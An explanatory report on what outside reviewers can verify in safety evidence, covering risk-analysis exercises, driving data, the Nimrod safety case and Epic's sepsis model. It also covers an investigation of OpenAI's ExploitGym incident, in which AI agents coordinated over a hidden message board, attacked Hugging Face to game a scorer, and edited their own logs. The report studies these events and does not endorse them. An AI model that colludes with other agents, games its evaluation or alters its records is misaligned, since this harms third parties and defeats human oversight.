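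Neither team had made an arithmetic error. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed some of the confusion to the exercise itself, because the teams had limited contact with plant staff and the accident descriptions were ambiguous about pipe length. The researchers therefore gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change, for five of the accidents.

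| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Unloading arm breaks or comes loose from a ship | 1,400 | 620 |
| Unloading arm breaks or comes loose from a truck | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Common assumptions brought the pipe estimates much closer together. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences were mostly within a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. In their own figures, however, estimates for the ship's arm still differed by a factor of about 600, and the spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold between the rounds. Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain whether this change corrected a mistake or introduced one.

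The disagreement over the truck's unloading arm came mainly from one team, which had split the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves off too early, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Failure data existed only for the first. The team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and its guesses pushed the total to 350 times the next highest estimate. Without that team, the estimates would have differed by up to a factor of 40. But the team was not obviously wrong, because an analyst who leaves out a cause for lack of data in effect sets its frequency to zero.

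The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the contents escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof broke. If one of the pressurised tanks burst, the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people was 570 metres in one analysis and 3,800 metres in another. Some countries use such distances to decide where people may live.

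A few disagreements arose because the physics was poorly understood. For example, the teams' estimates of how much ammonia evaporates when it spills onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. But Lauridsen and colleagues think the physics was mostly well understood, and they trace most of the differences in the frequency estimates to analysts' judgement, national habits and unequal access to data.

An analyst's own error range may give little warning of how much other teams' results would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A reviewer who sees a single analysis with a narrow range should probably not take the range at face value.

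Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report their assumptions clearly so that the authorities can trace and evaluate them, although they admit that complete reporting is difficult. The project itself is not fully reported. Its summary lists the lengths, hours and failure rates behind the pipe estimates, so anyone can retrace those estimates, but the seven teams' full reports remain unpublished, partly because they refer to confidential documents.

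In a third European exercise, teams from national safety authorities in Central and Eastern Europe each independently reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian chemical site (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*). The organisers first had to alter the analysis to disguise the site, which they could do only because the consultancy that had written it helped them understand the method. Inspectors who receive such an analysis without that help are in a worse position to understand it.

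### Predicting what operators will do

Accidents also depend on people. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that operators will fail at a task, such as shutting a valve in time. Researchers can test these estimates by putting real crews through the accident in a simulator.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the largest part of this work. Thirteen teams of analysts, using a variety of methods, predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in a simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews faced two simulated accidents, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water that feeds the generators. Each accident had an easier and a harder version, and together they gave the teams 15 possible failures to predict. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the group that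 assessed the predictions did not know how the crews had done until it had finished its review.

In the easier version of the burst-tube scenario, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would have helped them find it also failed, and seven of the 14 did not succeed.

The analysts' estimates for the same task varied significantly, despite detailed task descriptions and strict definitions of failure. Some estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. In some cases, analysts described the difficulty correctly but did not reflect it in their estimates. Others gave similar probabilities to tasks of very different difficulty. NRC also found that no method was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot assume that a particular method will err on the safe side.

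The experiment provides much less evidence about the easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, so most estimates for such a task are compatible with the result. By contrast, seven failures out of 14 are enough to show that an estimate of one in 1,000 is wrong.

The analysts also assumed too strong a link between one failure and the next. Analysts commonly assume that a crew that has failed at one step is more likely to fail at the following one. In the second accident, some crews did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all of those crews started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the predictions had been too pessimistic. NRC suggests that analysts should allow for the new information that reaches a crew as the accident develops. Even when an analysis states its assumption about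 dependence, a reviewer still has to check whether failure at one step makes failure at the next more or less likely.

The study did not examine whether two teams using the same method would get the same answer. NRC supported a follow-up, with organisations from five countries, to address limitations of the first study. The follow-up used a simulator at a US plant, as Forester, Dang and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned from the US HRA empirical study*. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) includes comparisons within each method. Analysts using the same method may still disagree if its instructions are vague. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes discrepancies in analysts' approaches to a lack of clear guidance.

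### Finding hazards without agreeing on numbers

One defence of risk analysis is that its main value lies in finding hazards, which it can do even if nobody can reproduce the numbers. The ammonia exercise gives this defence some support. All seven teams identified the most important accidents. In the first round, the six teams that calculated frequencies also largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all six put a burst truck tank among the least likely. A company deciding which hazard to deal with first could have used any of the six analyses.

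But the agreement had limits. The seventh team, which counted barriers, ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because counting barriers does not measure how strong each one is. When the six recalculated, one of them moved the same accident from last place to fourth out of 11. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against extending the result to accident prevention, because hazard analysis methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them. In the Halden study, many analysts did not even rank the tasks correctly by difficulty.

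Whether the defence works depends on the claim. Suppose the shuttle company claims to have looked for hazards systematically and dealt with those it found. A second team can do its own hazard analysis and compare the lists. If it finds that the company missed the shared power supply, the exercise was worthwhile, even if neither team knows how often the supply fails. But if the company claims that the brakes fail less than once in a million demands, it needs an estimate of the failure rate, and an error of a factor of 100 in that estimate could invalidate the claim.

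A rough estimate can still show whether a risk exceeds a limit if the estimate is far from that limit. The ammonia project used a hypothetical dense population around the plant, and the teams calculated how many people an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 per year would affect. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so the risk was too high by every team's estimate.

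Some errors also partly cancel when analysts combine many accidents. Five of the teams calculated how far from the plant a person's yearly risk of death would fall to one in a million, and got distances between 820 and 1,676 metres. These differ by a factor of two, whereas the differences for single accidents were far larger. For a risk of one in 100,000, however, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. A reviewer therefore needs to know how far the result is from the limit, and whether changing the disputed assumptions would move it to the other side of the limit.

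### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof is a kind of analysis that a second team can reproduce exactly. Its author writes the claim, the assumptions and every step of the reasoning in a symbolic language. A program called a proof checker then checks that each step follows from the assumptions, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a small set of fixed rules, and reports an error if one does not. Lean and Isabelle are two well-known systems of this kind.

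For the shuttle, engineers might prove that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian ahead, the braking software sends a command within 0.2 seconds. Unlike tests, the proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to test. To rerun the check, a reviewer needs the proof files, the right version of the checker and the exact software or design the proof describes. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the engineers or understand how they found the proof.

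A successful check establishes that the claim follows from the assumptions, but people still have to judge whether it is the right claim. In this example, a detector that never reports anyone would satisfy the claim, because the software would never have to send a command. A reviewer has to compare the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do, with what the company tells the public, such as "The shuttle stops for pedestrians", which is a much stronger promise.

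Reviewers also need to check the model of the world. Suppose the engineers prove that the shuttle, travelling at 5 metres per second, stops within 3.5 metres of detecting a pedestrian. It covers 1 metre in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. The engineers assume the brakes then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it stops after another 5² / (2 × 5), or 2.5 metres. On wet leaves the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, which would raise the total to 7.25 metres. The proof would still pass the checker, but the shuttle would travel more than twice as far as the theorem allows.

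What was proved may also differ from the machine on the road. A proof about a design does not cover mistakes in the code, and a proof about the code may not cover the compiler that translates it or the chip that runs it. Authors can also declare a convenient statement as an axiom or leave a placeholder where a difficult step should be. Proof systems can usually list these axioms and placeholders, and a reviewer should ask for the list, which is normally far shorter than the proof. The proof checker could contain an error, but its core can be small enough for someone else to write a second checker and run the same proof through it.

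A formal proof of the one-in-a-million figure for the brakes would have to state the assumption that the two channels fail independently, because multiplying their failure probabilities would fail the proof check without it. The reviewer would see that assumption listed, but would still have to inspect the wiring to learn whether it is true.

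## What can operational records show an outside reviewer?

The shuttle company's six months of driving logs, unlike the track trials, come from the real route with real pedestrians. But a reviewer cannot rerun those drives and has only what the company recorded and kept.

Operational records differ in what they capture and what they miss. An automatic recorder logs speed, braking and sensor readings whether or not anything goes wrong, but not why a person acted as they did. An incident report may include the reason, but it exists only if somebody noticed the incident and thought it worth reporting. Maintenance records show work on a machine only if somebody wrote it down. An AI transcript shows what the system did, but any written reasoning in it may be incomplete.

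A reviewer needs to check whether each of these records is complete, how much use it covers, what to compare it with, and whether it describes the version now in use.

| Check | Question about the shuttle's logs | Finding that would weaken the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Do the logs cover every trip and every event? | The recorder restarts after a hard stop and loses the minute before it |
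| Exposure | How far did the shuttle drive, and how often did it meet pedestrians? | Most of the distance was on a road closed to pedestrians |
| Comparison group | How often would human drivers injure someone on this route? | The company used a national average that includes motorways |
| Version | Which software and sensors produced the logs? | The company replaced the braking software in the fifth month |

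### Flight recorders

Aviation investigators have used such records for decades. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as altitude and engine power, and another for sound in the cockpit. After a crash, government investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer read the recorders in a laboratory. The manufacturer's engineers usually help, because they know what the signals mean, but the investigators write the findings. The investigators also compare the recordings with wreckage, radar tracks and maintenance files, so one source may fill a gap in another.

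In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Physical evidence and a photograph from the factory indicated that four bolts had been missing since workers removed the panel and put it back. Boeing could not find any record of that work, so a reviewer who relied on its paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

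The public sees less of this evidence than investigators do. US law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, but advances in AI have made it easier to reconstruct the audio from images in the agency's published files. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that people did this for a UPS cargo flight that crashed in Louisville, killing 15 people. The NTSB temporarily withdrew its public documents on thousands of investigations.

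### How much driving is enough?

Suppose the shuttle fleet drove 100,000 km in its six months and injured nobody. If injuries are independent and occur at a constant rate of *r* per million km, the expected number in 100,000 km is 0.1*r*, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.1*r*). This chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 30, so the record supports, with 95% confidence, only the conclusion that the rate is below about 30 injuries per million km.

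That is a weak claim. A human driver who injured someone once per million km on average on the same streets would have a 90% chance of completing 100,000 km without an injury, and a driver ten times worse would still have a 37% chance. Lowering the bound to one injury per million km would require about 3 million km without an injury, which would take the fleet 15 years at its present pace.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for deaths in *Driving to Safety*. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. The number of miles *n* that a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher satisfies

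(1 − 0.0000000109)^*n* = 0.05,

so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the fleet was in fact safer than human drivers.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can support claims about injuries sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a vehicle could avoid many minor collisions and still handle a few dangerous situations badly.

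The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. If the shuttle company replaced the braking software after 70,000 km, only the last 30,000 km apply to the current version, and the bound rises to 100 injuries per million km. The company could argue that the update left most of the shuttle's behaviour unchanged, so the earlier distance should still count in part. To assess that argument, a reviewer would need the details of the update as well as the logs.

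Distance may also be the wrong measure of exposure, because a shuttle can't hit a pedestrian on an empty street. If the logs record 60 occasions when a pedestrian stepped into the shuttle's path, and it stopped every time, the failure rate per encounter is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A reviewer needs sensor recordings from the whole route to confirm that count, because the software's list of encounters may omit pedestrians it never detected.

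### Crash data from driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, lets anyone download a list of its crashes and the miles its cars drove. An outsider can recalculate Waymo's crash rates and match the crashes to the reports the company filed with the national regulator. This is not quite a recalculation from raw records, because the download excludes the cars' sensor recordings and the mileage comes from Waymo alone.

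The choice of comparison group is harder to check. In a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. Human benchmarks usually come from police reports, and the regulator estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to police. If researchers don't correct for this, human drivers look safer than they are, but too large a correction makes them look more dangerous than they are, which favours Waymo. The 56.7 million miles are also only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so the result is weak evidence about deaths alone.

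Insurance claims are a partly separate record because the injured person usually starts the claim. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from the human benchmark. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about a quarter of the benchmark, at 95% confidence. The estimated reduction was 92%, or 90% against a benchmark of newer human-driven cars. Waymo took part in the study, so it was not a fully outside review, but the claims data did not depend on Waymo noticing its own crashes.

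For other companies, outsiders depend more on the regulator. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and NHTSA publishes the data. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without these details, readers can count crashes but cannot tell what happened or whether the software is still in use. In 2025, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo's were readable. The data also omits miles driven, so readers cannot calculate any company's crash rate from it alone.

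A report can also omit the most important part of an event. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Cruise had video of the whole event and played it, or tried to, at meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had hampered these attempts and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Someone who read only Cruise's first reports would have had no reason to suspect an omission, and would have needed the video file and enough time to watch it to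 the end to find it.

### Three outsiders at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

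Hugging Face, the victim, also had records, and its analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In early accounts, the motive was to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. Logs from Hugging Face's servers could show the break-in but could hardly have shown this motive.

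The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The period in scope was 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week.

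That left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the part of the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that took place after 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication or check its claims.

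### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

When the investigators arrived on 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 message board entries. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of about 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The full set arrived late on the last day of the visit, so the first draft of the report warned that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions.

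On a second visit, in early August, they tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of that activity. The company had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is reasonable for finding an attack but doesn't help much in learning how the agents came to organise one.

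For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The new transcripts were selected by a simple search that the investigators could inspect. The investigators repeated the test and concluded that agents in the new dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Allowing for gaps within the transcripts, they believed the transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity.

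With a sample of 100 messages, a figure of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The test also starts from messages on the main board, so it is weaker evidence about agents that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the same software, but the investigators did not check this estimate carefully. The test is still valuable because it compares one record with another. Without it, the investigators would have had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete.

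Their account changed as the dataset grew. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. Cotra said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carried reporting by The New York Times, that the team understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. If OpenAI had not extended the original two-day visit, the published account would probably have missed much of this.

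Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells*, asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the missing parts partly to resets of the environments in which the agents ran. Agents had also altered about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, although all the changes the investigators found were small. When an AI system can write to its own record, reviewers also need a separate record that the system cannot access.

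The other three checks show how far the findings extend. On exposure, the report says only that OpenAI launched at least "tens of thousands" of agents. The share that used the message board would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents, but only 1.3% if there were 90,000. The investigators think the impossible tasks were an important cause, but the records cannot show how much those tasks raised the rate because there is no comparison group of agents with solvable tasks.

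About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally limit its use for hacking. The findings are therefore strong evidence that such systems can coordinate an attack, but weak evidence of how often the public version of Sol would try to.

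### Using AI to read the logs

Semafor estimated that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. To read them all in six days, three people would each have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day. The investigators therefore used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify behaviour and write summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

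Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were often unreliable and made errors that took some time to catch. Wijk told The Indian Express that their main fault was being "very credulous". They tended to adopt the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Semafor reports that one analysis agent failed to recognize a clearly malicious act as such. A second agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the act. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is a weak check if both copies make the same kind of mistake.

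Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. Findings that a person can check directly are therefore more secure. For example, a person can confirm that agents coordinated by reading a message that assigns work to another agent, but confirming that something was absent is much harder. The scans found only weak signs that agents were trying to hide from humans, and the investigators acknowledge that they may have missed stronger cases.

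People read parts of the transcripts, but mostly passages the AI had picked out. Reading those can reveal that the AI misunderstood a passage, but not that it overlooked one. To estimate how much it overlooked, someone would have to read a random sample of transcripts in full. If Semafor's estimate is right, the average transcript was as long as seven or eight novels, so a sample of just ten would be about as long as 75 novels.

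Wijk and colleagues still think using AI was justified, because an investigation like theirs would have been impossible without it in the time they had. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. However, no realistic amount of time would have let three people read everything.

Kahn sees a warning here for OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor the reasoning of other models. The comparison is imperfect, since a live monitor may only have to flag a suspicious passage, while these agents had to piece together a week of events. But if both tend to treat what they read as true, a monitor may also accept an agent's excuse for its behaviour.

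### How independent was the investigation?

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder summarises the access METR thought a thorough one would need. It was considerably more than METR got:

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind most of the activity |
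| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI's own researchers could not use the internal model either, so the company did not single out the investigators. But nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the events with the model that mattered most. The investigators could analyse the records, but they could not test whether the same agents would behave the same way with possible tasks or different instructions.

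OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Where it did so, the two sides agreed on wording to mark the gap, and Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others, and readers have to trust that the paraphrases are accurate.

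OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They disclose in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure is unusually frank, but a fully independent reviewer would not feel that pressure.

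Some of the criticism came from close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it had covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Kahn quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who similarly said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way.

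A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said OpenAI may have limited an independent audit, but the letter cited the New York Times for this, so it is not separate evidence. The Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not released logs he had asked for. Common Dreams reports that two authors from the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

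The investigators argue that the exercise was valuable because outsiders saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and because the company supplied more data when they found gaps. They think it sets an excellent precedent, and OpenAI calls it an important one. OpenAI also says it will use what it learned to support future investigations better.

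The critics are right that the report cannot establish how serious the whole incident was or whether OpenAI has fixed the causes, but it does not claim to. On the questions it covers, it is much better evidence than a company's own account would have been. It reports errors in its own earlier drafts and estimates how much of the record is missing. The defence is weaker where it uses the word "precedent", because the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend the visit and hand over more data, whereas an air accident investigator does not need the manufacturer's invitation.

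Later arrangements have given outsiders more time. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise was published in October. In November OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is to work inside the company for four months.

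But OpenAI has kept much of its control, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued the company. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. It also says METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed.

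## What goes wrong when only the author can interpret the evidence?

Unlike the driving logs, the engineer's review of the shuttle's braking code may have left only a signed note that reads "reviewed, no concerns". A year later, even the engineer may not remember what the note meant.

### Missing reasons, definitions and records

The note records an expert's judgement but not the reasons for it. Developers use such judgements on difficult questions. For example, Anthropic has cited a survey of its own staff as evidence about what a model can do. Leaving out the reasons can hide confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember whatever supports an existing belief. An engineer who expected the code to be sound and skimmed it would leave the same note as one who spent a week looking for faults.

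Undefined terms can make a claim impossible to refute. Suppose the company claims that the shuttle "responds appropriately" to pedestrians. The company can call the response appropriate if the shuttle stops, and also if it only slows down, by saying that the pedestrian had time to step back. No trial could have counted against the claim, so the successful trials don't support it. A reviewer can expose the problem by asking, before the next trial, what result would make the company withdraw the claim.

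A company may also use a proprietary metric, a measure whose formula or definitions it doesn't disclose. For example, it might report a "pedestrian safety score" of 97 that is correct but based mostly on smooth braking, which the public may not care about.

A summary without the raw records can hide a bad result in an average. Nine stopping distances of 2.5 metres and one of 7.5 metres average 3 metres, and a reader who sees only the average won't know about the long one.

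Some records make sense only with the author's software, or with knowledge that nobody wrote down. The shuttle's logs might have a column that reads "mode 3", which the company's engineers know means the safety driver was braking. A reviewer who didn't know this would credit the driving software with the driver's stops.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

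That finding comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a UK government inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. In the executive summary, which a training company has posted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

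BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot pipe hazard had both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

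A careful reader of those reports would probably have noticed the open hazards, so inspection might have been enough. The ministry and QinetiQ depended on the author's account mainly because they did not check it against the reports. QinetiQ was also less independent than its title suggests, because its customer was the ministry team that wrote the third part.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, but this was weak evidence. Even if the fleet had lost no aircraft in this way in 30 years, the true rate could still have been as high as one loss every ten years, at 95% confidence. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the record for fires caused by refuelling was about 15 years long, and the rate of those losses could have been as high as one every five years. Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture of a hot-air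 duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Their authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but did not check the substance. The people at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrod were the most likely to know about fuel leaks, but none of them had helped to write its safety case, and few knew it existed.

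BAE Systems apologised for failings in applying its internal procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the risks rather than assume safety.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model.

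Researchers usually rate such a model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alerts against false ones at every alert threshold. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, which they called substantially worse than Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

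Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic's calculations were not necessarily wrong, and one researcher says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". But Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Few outsiders could have noticed this from Epic's own evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers' complaint about "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

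The model's measured accuracy also depended on when its predictions were made. The first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that examined this problem, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports the results. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only those made before the first signs of treatment. A reader who saw only the 0.87 would not know that it partly reflected doctors' suspicions.

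After another study found that the model's alerts came late, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that the researchers had set a higher alert threshold than most hospitals use and had not tested the updated version. The threshold affects how early alerts arrive and how many patients the model misses, but it can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

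The updated version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) could cite only a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source for those figures. They then tested the original and updated versions on the same patients at four health systems, and Epic's figures held up.

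| Version | Tested by | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wong and colleagues (2021) | 38,455 stays at one hospital | 0.63 |
| Original | Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 encounters at four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Updated | Epic | Three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Updated | Wong and colleagues (2026) | The same 227,091 encounters | 0.82 to 0.92 |

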